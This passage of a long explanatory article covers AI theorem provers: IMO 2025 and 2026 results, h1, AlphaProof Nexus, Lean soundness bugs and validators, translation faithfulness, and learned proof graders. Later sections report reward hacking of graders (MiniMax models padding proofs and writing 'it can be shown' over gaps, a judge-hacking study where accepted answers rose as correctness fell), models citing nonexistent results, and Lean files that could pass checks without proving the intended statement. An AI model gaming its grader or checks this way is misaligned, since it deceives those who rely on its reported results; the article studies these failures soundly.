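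The announced scores may also overstate how well AI systems did overall, because a developer whose system did badly could have withheld its score. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* notes that no formal rules governed AI participation in 2025, and that human contestants' marks are published even when they are zero.

### The gap in the 2025 problems

Epoch AI argued in August 2025 that the contest could not show whether language models had caught up with AlphaProof. The argument relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. In *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)*, Chen (2025) rates problems from 0 to 60 in steps of 5. A 25 is a medium problem, the easiest that might trouble members of a top team. A 40 is too hard to be the middle problem on either day's paper, and no country should expect full marks on it. A 50 is "brutal", the hardest a serious timed exam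 can include.

| | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 rating | 5 | 25 | 45 | 10 | 35 | 40 |
| Google DeepMind's 2024 systems | Solved | Solved | – | Solved | – | Solved |
| 2025 rating | 5 | 20 | 25 | 15 | 15 | 50 |
| Gemini and OpenAI's model | Solved | Solved | Solved | Solved | Solved | – |

The hardest problem AlphaProof solved had a difficulty rating of 40. No 2025 problem was rated between 25 and 50, so a model that could solve nothing harder than a 25 would have scored 35 points, the same as a model that could solve a 45. Because of this gap, Aristotle's results could not show that it had overtaken AlphaProof.

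This was bad luck. The only other Olympiad since 2000 with at least five problems rated 25 or below was in 2001, and the only other problems rated 50 appeared in 2007 and 2020.

Epoch AI also argued that earlier models had reached this level. In May 2025, Google announced that Deep Think could solve a problem rated 30 from that year's US national Olympiad. In MathArena's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already public, solved the 2025 problem rated 25.

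The solutions support this reading. Problem 3, the hardest that the models solved, concerns functions f that turn positive whole numbers into positive whole numbers and obey this rule for every a and b:

```
f(a) divides b^a − f(b)^f(a)
```

Contestants have to find the smallest c for which f(n) is never more than cn. The answer is 4, and much of the proof comes from substituting obvious values:

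1. Let a and b both equal n. Then f(n) divides nⁿ − f(n)^f(n). It also divides the second term, so it must divide nⁿ.
2. Substituting prime numbers shows that either f(n) = n for every n, or f(p) = 1 for every odd prime p.
3. In the latter case, suppose an odd prime p divides f(n). Let a = n and b = p. Then p divides pⁿ − 1, which is impossible because p divides pⁿ. So f(n) has no odd prime factors and is a power of 2.
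4. Further substitutions show that f(n) is at most 4n, and an example reaches that limit.

Epoch AI found that the models' proofs followed this standard route with small variations. Problem 1 was the easiest for people, but the models needed paragraphs of algebra for the step that removes a line along one side of the triangle, which a person can see at a glance. Epoch AI suggests that the models lacked spatial intuition and made up for it with longer reasoning.

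Epoch AI did see progress in reliability. Each model had only one submission per problem, and all five proofs had no logical gaps even though no program could check them.

The objection is a good reason to limit what we conclude from the 2025 contest. It is much weaker as evidence that AlphaProof was ahead, because it rests on a single algebra problem that took AlphaProof days. AlphaProof also failed on the snail puzzle, which Chen rated as easier, at 35. The public version of Deep Think failed the same puzzle in all six of Epoch AI's attempts. Chen's scale measures difficulty for well-trained students, and long, error-prone detail raises a problem's rating. Such a problem may be easier than its rating suggests for a program that can work through dozens of cases. Chen also calls the ratings a personal opinion and advises readers not to take them seriously.

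### Full marks in 2026

In July 2026, 666 students took part in the Olympiad in Shanghai, and seven got full marks. Huawei and Xiaohongshu (known in English as RedNote) said their models also got full marks, according to an AFP report in The Standard. Xiaohongshu said developers received the problems after the students had finished, had to submit within a time limit and could not intervene during the test. The organisers then graded the solutions. Xiaohongshu's model, dots-note-3.0, was the lightest in a family of three, Richard Chen reported in the South China Morning Post.

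Other models may have done equally well. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and said that all four scored 42. His test was informal and did not use the organisers' graders.

A perfect score includes the hardest problem on the paper, so it leaves no gap like the one in 2025. The difficulty of that problem is less certain, because *IMO 2026 Solution Notes* (Chen, 2026) gives solutions but no ratings. Problem 3, at least, seems to require more than obvious substitutions. In it, Liu Bang and Xiang Yu divide a stick of length 1. Liu marks up to n points, Xiang marks up to n more, and the stick is cut at every mark. They then take turns choosing pieces, starting with Liu, and contestants must find the largest total length Liu can guarantee.

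With n = 1, Liu should divide the stick into pieces of 1/3 and 2/3. If Xiang cuts the longer piece, one part is at least 1/3 and the other at most 1/3. Liu takes the longest and shortest of the three pieces, leaving Xiang with the piece of length 1/3. Cutting the shorter piece is worse for Xiang, so Liu can always get at least 2/3. In general, Liu can guarantee 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1) by dividing the stick in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 and so on.

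The hard part is showing that Liu can never do better. The proof in the solution notes compares the total lengths of different sets of Liu's pieces. There are 2ⁿ⁺¹ such sets, so two of the totals must be very close, and Xiang can cut those two sets to match each other almost completely. Chen gives a stick for n = 5 on which every version of another natural strategy fails. In that strategy, Xiang works on the two longest pieces at each step, either halving the longest or cutting it to match the other.

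### h1: a general model in a loop with Lean

General models also learned to write Lean proofs well. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a model needs an elaborate search program around it. The paper's title refers to the "bitter lesson", a claim by the computer scientist Richard Sutton that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods built on human expertise.

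h1 is a harness, meaning the software that gives a model its tools and decides when to call it. It works as follows:

1. The model receives a Lean file containing the theorem and an unfinished proof.
2. It reasons and edits the file over a number of turns. Lean compiles each edit and returns any errors and the goals that remain. The model can also search Mathlib and test fragments of a proof.
3. When the model submits the file, or runs out of turns, a separate program checks the proof against the original statement. It rejects placeholders and added assumptions.
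4. If the proof fails, a language model condenses the attempt into a summary of what worked, what failed and which lemmas were useful. The prover continues from the current file with that summary.
5. The loop ends when the checker accepts a proof or the money runs out.

This loop does not instruct the model to break the theorem into lemmas or explore several branches, though the model can do either. The loop also does not let the model quit, and the instructions tell it not to give up just because a problem is open. One successful attempt went through 1,123 rounds of summarising, and the longest took 95 hours.

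h1 proved all six problems from the 2026 Olympiad with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at about $8 per problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro also proved all six in the same loop, at $54 per problem. Moalla and colleagues chose GPT-5.6 Sol partly because OpenAI had released it before the contest, so it could not have seen the solutions in training. These runs did not follow the contest's time limits, and the loop started from formal statements that Axiom Math had written.

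Two systems by overlapping teams add to this evidence. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, which uses Anthropic's Fable 5 without further training and also proved all six problems. *EUREKA* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that mainly used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an inexpensive model whose weights anyone can download. That system proved five of the six problems from 2025 and five from 2026, but it did not prove the stick problem.

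Moalla and colleagues also compared h1 with AlphaProof on 100 research conjectures that people had already settled and translated into Lean. AlphaProof's published score was 50. With the cheap open model DeepSeek V4 Flash, h1 matched that score with an estimated spending limit of less than $0.30 per problem, and reached 64 at $4.89. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 78.

This is much better evidence about difficulty than results from two different years' Olympiads, because both systems attempted the same formal statements. It does not show that a simple loop is a better design than tree search, because AlphaProof's network was small and the general models are newer. The general models also learned from far more text, which may have included some of the known solutions.

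### AlphaProof Nexus: the same model with and without the extra search

Google DeepMind ran a closer comparison of designs. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, built four agents that all used Gemini 3.1 Pro to write Lean proofs:

| Agent | Can call AlphaProof | Shares drafts between attempts |
|---|---|---|
| A, the basic loop | No | No |
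| B | Yes | No |
| C | No | Yes |
| D, the full system | Yes | Yes |

Agent A writes a draft and revises it using Lean's error messages, much like h1. In C and D, several copies of the prover contribute to a shared pool of unfinished drafts. A cheaper language model compares the drafts on plausibility, clarity and novelty. The system turns these comparisons into ratings like those of chess players and uses them to choose which drafts to develop. The ratings help because Lean can accept or reject a finished proof but cannot show which of two unfinished ones is more promising.

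In the full system, AlphaProof is a tool that Gemini calls to fill gaps in a proof. The paper illustrates this with Problem 125 from a catalogue of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. The problem concerns two sets of numbers: those that use only the digits 0 and 1 when written in base 3 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9 and so on), and those that do the same in base 4 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16 and so on). Each number in the first set is added to every number in the second. The question is whether the sums make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to N, once N is large enough. Gemini's answer was no, and it divided the proof into four parts. AlphaProof proved three but failed on the last. Gemini then broke that part into smaller lemmas, based on the fact that some powers of 3 are close to powers of 4, and AlphaProof proved those.

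The researchers ran the full system on 353 open Erdős problems, and it solved nine. They then gave those nine to the other agents. The basic loop solved all nine, which surprised the researchers because simple loops had done poorly when the team was planning the project. AlphaProof on its own solved none. The basic loop also solved none when it used smaller Gemini models, so the strength of the language model mattered a great deal.

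The full system still had an advantage on the hardest problems. It was two to five times cheaper than the simpler agents on two of the six problems with detailed cost figures, and roughly twice as expensive on the other four. The test included only problems that the full system had already solved, so it did not measure how many of the other 344 the basic loop might have solved.

Moalla and colleagues later ran h1 on the six problems with the same Gemini model. On five of them, a single attempt succeeded 82.5 per cent of the time at an average cost of $121 per success, compared with 76 per cent and $317 for the full Nexus system. On the sixth, Problem 125, all sixteen h1 attempts failed because Lean ran out of time, whereas the full system had found a proof. The more elaborate search therefore still had some value, although one problem is too few to say how much. Tsoukalas and colleagues expect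 its advantage to shrink as language models improve.

### What specialized and general provers cost

PutnamBench, a collection of 672 past problems from an American undergraduate contest, allows a broader comparison. Some of the provers below use a model trained specially for Lean, while others put a general model in a loop or a fixed workflow:

| Prover | Main ingredient | Proved | Cost per problem |
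|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | Model trained for Lean | 86.5% | $300 (outside estimate) |
| Leanstral 1.5 | Model trained for Lean | 87.5% | $4 |
| Goedel-Architect | General models in a fixed workflow | 88.8% | $1.47 |
| h1 with DeepSeek V4 Flash | General model in a loop | 89.0% | $1.08 |
| h1 with GPT-5.5 | General model in a loop, with repeat attempts | 100% | $17.86 |
| EUREKA | General model in a loop, with optional helpers | 99.7% | $0.17 |

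Specially trained models no longer score higher than general models on this benchmark, and their proofs aren't cheaper either. The prices are only roughly comparable, because each team calculates them differently and the price of using a model keeps changing. They also exclude training costs, but this favours general models less than it might seem to, because developers train those models for many other purposes anyway.

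AlphaProof cost far more to run on Olympiad problems. Tsoukalas and colleagues put the cost of 27.5 TPU-hours at about $60. At that rate, the 500 TPU-days per problem behind AlphaProof's best result on past Olympiads would cost about $26,000. This estimate is rough because the chips may have differed, but it is thousands of times h1's cost of $8 per problem in 2026.

### What remains of search

These loops have no dedicated proof tree and no value network, but they still try steps, check them and revise. The language model has taken over most of the decisions that AlphaProof's search program made with numbers:

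| Task | AlphaProof | h1 | EasyProver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose a step | The policy writes a tactic | The model edits the proof | The model edits the proof and tries several tactics at once |
| Choose what to pursue | Value estimates and visit counts | The model's own reasoning | A parent agent reads its helpers' results |
| Keep track of progress | A search tree | The current file and a written summary | A separate workspace for each helper |
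| Accept a proof | Lean | Lean | Lean |

EasyProver is organized most like a tree. A parent agent starts helpers to pursue different strategies or lemmas, and those helpers can start their own. EasyProver used more than 300 helpers on the hardest proofs. When a helper returns a lemma or a counterexample, the parent reads it and decides which branches to continue.

In EUREKA's runs, the model usually did most of its reasoning early and then tested candidate steps in Lean. On mathematical problems, 24 per cent of turns in the first tenth of a run contained long reasoning, compared with less than 2 per cent in the last tenth. The first recorded run solved only 5 of 24 problems from the two Olympiads and the 2025 Putnam contest, but restarting from saved work brought the total to 22. Much of the system's success therefore came from continued work on the same problems, as AlphaProof's had.

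The details of the loop also affect performance. When Moalla and colleagues took away h1's tools for searching Mathlib and testing fragments, its score on 100 Putnam problems fell from 69 to 49. Removing the written summaries reduced its score on the full benchmark from 598 to 554. A general model needs good access to Lean and some memory of its failures, even if nobody tells it how to search.

A language model can also misjudge its own progress. Tsoukalas and colleagues looked at the highest-rated drafts for problems that Nexus had failed to solve. Many left the whole difficulty in one unproved lemma that merely restated the theorem, despite explicit instructions not to. Others relied on supposedly well-known results that did not exist. The misleading ratings wasted effort, but Lean still rejected the unfinished proofs.

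General models can now do much of what formal search systems did, and AlphaProof has become a tool that a language model can call. Aarhus University, where one of the Nexus researchers works, says that the strongest systems of both kinds are now typically software harnesses built around frontier language models. Human experts still have to check the natural-language proofs.

One simple loop may not be enough for the largest problems. h1 works on a single file, and Moalla and colleagues expect bigger projects to need many agents that share results. They cite OpenAI's use of about 10,000 agents, which exchanged millions of messages over 88 hours, to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

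## What does a machine-checked proof leave for people to check?

General models now find many of the proofs, but Lean still checks them. When its kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms the proof uses, provided that the kernel never accepts an invalid proof. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), which describes a large collaboration that used Lean, says that people can trust a Lean proof "modulo" the correctness of the kernel.

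Anyone relying on a machine-checked proof still has to know whether the proof added assumptions, whether the checking software works, and whether the formal statement means the same as the original problem. Software helps a lot with the first two questions, but much less with the third.

### Added assumptions

Any Lean file can declare new axioms. A file could declare Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line, and the kernel would accept the proof.

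AlphaProof's final check ruled this out, because Hubert and colleagues allowed only the three axioms that are built into Lean:

- Two statements that imply each other are equal.
- If there is at least one object of some kind, Lean may pick one, even without a rule for choosing it.
- Objects that a definition treats as equivalent, such as the fractions 1/2 and 2/4, become equal.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* calls these axioms standard and benign. Listing a proof's axioms also exposes unfinished work, because Lean records every `sorry` as an axiom. The same list would have shown that two of Aristotle's 2025 proofs included calculations the kernel did not check.

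This is enough when a proof's author is honest. The manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which contain code written to mislead people or exploit bugs. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category.

That is a sensible precaution even if no AI system intends to cheat. A Lean file can define its own notation and run programs while Lean compiles it. *AXLE* (2026), a paper on tools for working with Lean proofs, notes that such features give a file many ways to compile without proving the intended statement. For instance, a file could redefine the symbol ≤ so that a hard inequality becomes an easy one that looks the same. A model that learns from accepted proofs could find such a trick by trial and error. Invalid proofs have already got into published results. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), at least three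 proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained for Lean, passed because of a bug in Lean that its developers have since fixed.

Validators such as SafeVerify and Comparator compare each submission with a trusted copy of the problem. h1 uses SafeVerify. EUREKA uses Comparator, which comes from the organization that develops Lean and works roughly like this:

1. Someone trustworthy writes a file that contains the formal statement but no proof.
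2. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, where its code cannot affect the rest of the computer.
3. It confirms that the submission proves the identical statement, including every definition the statement uses.
4. It rejects any axiom that is not on a short list.
5. It runs the whole proof through the kernel again, outside the sandbox.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of mathematical conjectures, also runs the model in one isolated container and uses Comparator to check the result in another, which has a clean copy of Lean. People then have to trust only the kernel, Comparator, the sandbox and the statement itself.

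### Bugs in the checker

A soundness bug lets someone prove False, a statement that should have no proof and from which every other statement follows. Lean's developers fixed five such bugs between July and September 2026, and AI helped find all of them. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol (The Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.1*, 2026).

The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", produced with AI assistance, that contained no placeholders and passed Lean's kernel. It passed only because the kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition.

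skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the developers' account of what happened. The false disproof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker, because of a second, unrelated bug. The developers posted a fix an hour after receiving a report of the kernel bug. Comparator was no protection by itself, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), since it relied on the same kernel.

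OpenAI's internal models found three more bugs, which the developers fixed in September. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) explains that all three are triggered only by deliberately constructed input, so they matter when a proof comes from an untrusted source. The bugs cast little doubt on AlphaProof's Olympiad proofs, because those are ordinary Lean code that experts have read and annotated.

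Lean's developers responded by investing in more independent checkers. The Lean Kernel Arena publicly tests checkers on valid and invalid proofs. Comparator can now run a proof through several kernels, so a false proof would have to exploit a bug in every one to pass. This is unlikely if their developers wrote them separately, but some kernels share code or ideas. In July, a kernel called lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had adapted the relevant part from the official one.

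### What a missing hypothesis can do

None of these tools can check whether the trusted statement is the right one. According to its manual, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement".

Here is an invented example. Two problems ask about positive whole numbers x and y, and someone translates both into Lean but leaves out the word "positive". Lean's natural numbers include 0, so the problems change:

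| Problem | With "positive" | Without "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| Prove that x² = 2y² has no solution | True, because the square root of 2 is not a fraction | False, because x = 0 and y = 0 is a solution |
| Prove that x² = 61y² + 1 has a solution | True, but the smallest x is 1,766,319,049 | Trivial, because x = 1 and y = 0 is a solution |

The first mistake is easy to discover. A prover can't prove the statement, and if it tries to disprove it, it finds a counterexample at once. The second mistake is more dangerous because the prover succeeds with a one-line proof that Lean accepts, and anyone who looks only at the result will think the prover has solved a hard problem.

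Extra hypotheses can be just as misleading. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) gives the example of an inequality that holds for any numbers a and b that are at least 0. If a translator writes "at least 1" instead, Lean will accept a proof that doesn't cover a = 0.5. In the extreme case, the hypotheses contradict each other. No number is both less than 3 and greater than 5, so a statement that assumes one exists is true whatever it concludes.

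Lean's own conventions can also change a statement's meaning. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) gives the example of 3/2 = 1.5. If the translator does not specify the kind of number, Lean may use whole-number division, which rounds down, so that 3/2 = 1 becomes a provable theorem. Lean also defines the square root of a negative number as 0, so a theorem can cover cases that its author never meant to include.

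### How often translations go wrong

Before the 2024 Olympiad, Hubert and colleagues tested the model that translated AlphaProof's training problems. It produced one translation for each of 50 past Olympiad problems, and a panel of about three Lean experts judged them. The panel accepted 60 per cent overall:

| Subject | Correct translations |
|---|---|
| Algebra | 81.3% |
| Number theory | 76.9% |
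| Combinatorics | 33.3% |

The procedure included a vote among several candidate translations, a syntax check and quick attempts by AlphaProof to prove or disprove the statement, but two in five translations were still wrong. The model did better on the contest problems. In a side experiment, it correctly translated P1, P2 and P6, the three problems AlphaProof solved, so AlphaProof's score may not have depended on the human translators. But someone still had to read the translations to know that they were right.

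People also find it difficult to formalize problems. Experts failed to formalize the 2024 snail problem within a day, and widely used benchmarks contain mistakes. Hubert and colleagues had to correct a collection called miniF2F, in which some statements were false and others had contradictory hypotheses.

Moalla and colleagues found more mistakes when they ran h1 on 236 problems from Formal Conjectures, a public collection of research questions in Lean. h1 settled eight that the collection listed as open, but also produced short disproofs that exposed faulty statements. One was a version of the Poincaré conjecture that lacked a hypothesis. The conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in the early 2000s, says that a three-dimensional space that meets certain conditions must be a three-dimensional sphere. Each condition is needed. If the space didn't have to be finite in extent, for example,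 ordinary infinite space would be a counterexample. The maintainers have since corrected most of the faulty statements.

A very short disproof of a famous conjecture is an obvious warning that its formal statement may contain an error. Such disproofs probably reveal only some of the errors, because a statement that is true but too weak can't be disproved.

Mickus and Petkevičius looked for weak statements in a project that aims to multiply large whole numbers faster than the best known methods. Participants had divided the work into ten "missions", and the project's website marked five as proved. The proofs covered everything intended in three of the five, but only particular numerical cases of a general claim in the other two. In a separate session, a DeepSeek model produced 21 theorems that Lean accepted but that made no progress on the target. In both cases, counting accepted theorems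 would have overstated the project's progress.

### Harmless in training, misleading in use

Wrong translations did little harm in AlphaProof's training, because each was only an exercise. If AlphaProof had been given the faulty version of x² = 61y² + 1, it would have learned that trying small numbers can prove that a solution exists. That is true, though less useful than what it would have learned from the real problem. At the contest, the translation had to be right, because the translated statement was the one AlphaProof had to prove.

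When Lean accepts a proof, someone still has to compare the formal statement with the original problem to know whether the system has solved it. For most Olympiad problems, this is much less work than checking a proof, because the statement is only a few lines long.

Research theorems are harder to check because their meaning can depend on definitions that themselves depend on other definitions. Yanahama and Sannai built Lean Compass, a tool that finds the parts a person needs to read. It leaves out anything that appears only in a proof, because the kernel has already checked the proofs, but keeps every definition that could change what the theorem means. For one theorem about random motion, it cut the list from 227 items to 14. In a cryptography project that consisted largely of definitions, it removed only 27 per cent of items on average. The tool assumes that Lean's standard library and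 Mathlib are correct. Review time also does not always fall in proportion to the length of the list.

### Can language models check the translation?

In 2026 several research groups used language models to compare formal statements with the original text. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Turing Agent*, describe a system that translates research theorems and then proves them:

1. An agent looks for suitable definitions in existing Lean libraries, adds any that are missing and writes the formal statement.
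2. Lean checks that the statement compiles.
3. The agent compares the statement and its definitions with the original theorem. It looks for changes in the objects, the assumptions, the conclusion, and the order of "for every" and "there is".
4. It revises the statement until it passes both checks. The statement then stays fixed while other agents build the proof.
5. An independent kernel checks the finished proof, and a reviewing agent compares the proof with the original argument.

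Changing the order of "for every" and "there is" can make a true statement false. "For every number there is a larger one" is true, but "there is a number larger than every number" is false.

Chen and colleagues tested the translation stage on 143 theorems from theoretical computer science:

| Model | Statements that compile | Statements judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 97.2% | 57.3% |
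| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.3% | 61.5% |

More than a third of the translations therefore compiled but failed the comparison with the original. The workflow, including its review stage, still seems to help, since the general coding agent Claude Code got only about 29 per cent right with the same DeepSeek model. These theorems come from recent research papers, so a success rate close to AlphaProof's 60 per cent on Olympiad problems does not mean that translation has stopped improving.

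The judge in this test was also a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol. Mickus and Petkevičius cite a study of two other models that shows how such judges can fail. When Gemini 3.8 Flash classified a result as formalized, it was wrong 17.9 per cent of the time, because the formal statement was too weak. GPT-6 Sol never made this mistake, but it accepted only 52.4 per cent of the results that had been formalized. A cautious judge is safer for oversight than a lenient one, because its errors send correct statements to a person for another look rather than let wrong ones through.

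Software can sometimes replace this judgement with a proof. If an expert has already written a trusted translation, a prover can try to show that the new one is equivalent to it. A proof shows that the new translation is correct if the expert's is, but failure to find one may only mean that the prover ran out of time. Another method uses several simpler statements that together capture the theorem's meaning. The translation has to imply each of them, and together they have to imply the translation. Somebody still has to write the simpler statements correctly.

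### Formal guarantees beyond mathematics

In software, the equivalent of a formal statement is a specification, a precise description of what a program must do. Suppose a specification requires only that a sorting program return a list in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because the specification doesn't require the list to contain the original items.

Ganguly and colleagues found faulty specifications when they tested EUREKA on program-verification benchmarks. EUREKA refuted one of 189 tasks in one collection, because the statement lacked a necessary condition, and nine of 600 in another. The ten successful refutations cost 26 cents in total, so trying to disprove a specification is a cheap way to look for errors before relying on it.

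Even a correct proof covers only part of a working program. *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (bumbledraven, 2026) is an online discussion of a program that had two bugs despite its proofs. One commenter pointed out that both bugs were outside what the proofs covered. The first let an attacker make the program unavailable, which the specification did not rule out. The second was in the software that runs Lean programs.

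Most tasks people give AI systems have no agreed specification. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes extending formal guarantees to some of these tasks. The approach has three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that provides a proof that the system meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee may limit the probability of harm rather than rule it out.

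For example, an AI system might control the gates of a dam. The model would describe rainfall and the flow of water, and the specification might require the yearly chance of flooding a nearby town to stay below one in a million. As with AlphaProof, people would not have to trust the system that found the control plan or the proof. They could check the proof with a small verifier and concentrate on whether the model and the specification were right.

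Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to mathematical models, not to the physical world. A proof about the dam would be worthless if the model underestimated the heaviest rain. Dickson also argues that the most serious threats from AI involve systems too complex to model in enough detail, such as the human body.

*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) similarly warns that a safety proof has the same gap as a Lean proof, because it establishes only the formal statement. The logic itself is less of a worry. If a claim such as "this program never deletes a file" were false, some finite run of the program would show the deletion and contradict any proof of the claim, so a proof system free of contradictions cannot prove a false claim of this kind. But a proof that the program never deletes a file would not help a user whose program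 overwrote the file, if the specification mentioned only deletion.

Supporters of guaranteed safety can reply that every safety argument depends on assumptions about the world, and that writing those assumptions down lets other people examine them. This reply is strong for dams, power grids and other systems where engineers can measure the important quantities and agree on limits. It is much weaker for an assistant that is supposed to give honest advice or summarise a dispute fairly. To prove that its answers were acceptable, someone would first have to define "honest" and "fair" precisely enough for a computer to check, and Demski doubts anyone can.

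## Can a learned grader be trusted to judge written proofs?

A proof in ordinary language has no formal statement for a kernel to check, so someone has to read it and decide whether it is right. Mathematicians do this at the Olympiad, but they could not keep up with a model in training. Suppose a model writes 16 proofs for each of 17,500 practice problems, and an expert needs ten minutes to read each one. Grading them all once would take more than 20 years of full-time work, and the model's new proofs would need grading as it improved.

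Grading with an answer key is fast, but it trains a model to produce answers rather than proofs. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave language models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Many models put a final answer in a box even when the problem asked only for a proof, probably because their training had rewarded boxed answers. On one problem, the model QwQ correctly worked out that every even number satisfies the condition, then boxed only the number 2.

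Developers therefore use learned graders, which are language models that read a problem and a proof, sometimes with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and return a score. That score can be the success signal in reinforcement learning. *MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls its grader "the environment from which the policy receives learning signal". Lean has this role in AlphaProof, but a learned grader can be wrong about whether a proof is valid.

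### Guiding a search or deciding the result

AlphaProof also depends on a learned judgement, its value function, but this only guides the search, so its mistakes cannot cause a wrong proof to be accepted. If a learned grader wrongly approves a finished proof and nothing else checks it, the system submits the proof as a solution.

How much harm a grader's mistake does depends on what the grade is for:

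| Use of the grade | What happens if a wrong proof gets a high grade |
|---|---|
| Choosing which draft to develop | The system wastes computation |
| Choosing which proof to submit | The user receives a wrong proof |
| Rewarding attempts in training | The model learns to write more proofs like it |

A natural-language system may use one grader for all three purposes. Both kinds of system include learned judgements that can be wrong, but in AlphaProof the Lean proof checker, which is more dependable, can override them.

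### When correct proofs are rare

How far we can trust the proofs a grader accepts depends on both the grader's accuracy and how often the model writes correct proofs.

A hypothetical grader accepts 90 per cent of correct proofs and 10 per cent of wrong ones. If it grades 10,000 attempts and 20 per cent are correct, it accepts 1,800 correct proofs and 800 wrong ones, so 69 per cent of the accepted proofs are correct. On a harder set of problems, where only 1 per cent of 10,000 attempts are correct, the same grader accepts 90 correct proofs and 990 wrong ones, so only 8 per cent of the accepted proofs are correct.

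Requiring several graders to agree helps a lot if their mistakes are independent. Three such graders would all accept a correct proof 73 per cent of the time and a wrong one only once in a thousand:

| Graders | Correct attempts out of 10,000 | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted | Accepted proofs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2,000 | 1,800 | 800 | 69% |
| One | 100 | 90 | 990 | 8% |
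| Three, independent | 100 | 73 | 10 | 88% |
| Three, with a shared blind spot | 100 | 73 | 496 | 13% |

In the last row, each grader is still 90 per cent accurate, but 5 per cent of the wrong proofs contain a mistake that none of the three can detect. This removes almost all the benefit. Language models are trained on much the same text, often with similar methods, so they are likely to miss some of the same mistakes.

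### Training a model to please its grader

The example also assumes that the wrong proofs stay the same. In reinforcement learning they change, because the model learns which wrong proofs the grader accepts.

The Chinese AI company MiniMax ran into this while developing its M2 models. It trained a model to write proofs, with one language model as the grader, and for several hundred rounds of training the scores looked healthy. MiniMax's *MaxProof*, the company's own account of the work, describes what had changed in the proofs. MiniMax compared the grader's scores with those of a separate scorer that took no part in the training:

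| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs that the grader scored high and the separate scorer scored low | 2.9% | 8.0% |
| Length of a proof | 3,500 characters | 10,000 characters |
| Proofs opening with "To prove" or "To solve" | About 80% | 10% |
| Proofs opening with "We are given" | 10% | 90% |

A longer proof is more likely to contain the keywords in a marking scheme, and a familiar layout makes a proof look like a model answer. The model also learned to write "it can be shown" in place of the difficult step. In the 2025 problem about sunny lines, for example, such a proof might state that one line must run along a side of the triangle but omit the count of edge points that proves it. An expert would notice the gap at once, but the grader sometimes gave such proofs high scores because the rest was correct.

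This is a mild version of what Demski predicted for models that learn from outcomes. The writing shifted towards whatever raised the score, but people could still see this when they looked for it.

It is hard to measure how far a model has deceived a grader of proofs, because no program can settle which proofs are wrong. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, avoided the difficulty by using school arithmetic. The grader saw each problem and the model's solution but not the correct answer, which Wang kept for measuring the results. For a small model with half a billion parameters, 150 steps of training had these effects:

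| Grader | Answers the grader accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

With the weakest grader, the model ended up getting almost every answer wrong, and the grader accepted them all. The strongest grader did much better, but late in training it still accepted about half of the wrong answers. In one wrong answer it accepted, a somewhat larger model had correctly worked out that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

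Wang also trained both models with the answer key as the reward. The larger one improved by about 5 percentage points, which it had not done with any of the graders. The smaller one did not detectably improve, so the grader may not be the cause of the flat result in the last row of the table. These are small models on easy problems, so we can infer little from their error rates about today's best graders. But the experiment does show that a grader's acceptance rate can rise while the work gets worse.

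*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) points out that training can reinforce a trick that exploits a grader's weakness only when the model tries it and the grader rewards it. Before reinforcement learning, the model in that study used a trick from one of 14 families in only 19 of 174,760 responses. A list of a grader's flaws therefore doesn't show which ones training will exploit. Testing the grader on ordinary proofs isn't enough either, since those proofs may not contain the tricks a model would learn later.

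### A grader that is hard to please

For its next model, M3, MiniMax designed a grader on the principle that accepting a wrong proof is much worse than rejecting a correct one. A rejected proof is one lost example, whereas the model will imitate a wrong proof that scores well. Chen and colleagues describe four stages:

1. Simple rules give zero to proofs that are empty, repetitive or too long.
2. A language model strips out stock openings, step headings and "verification" sections, so that layout has less influence.
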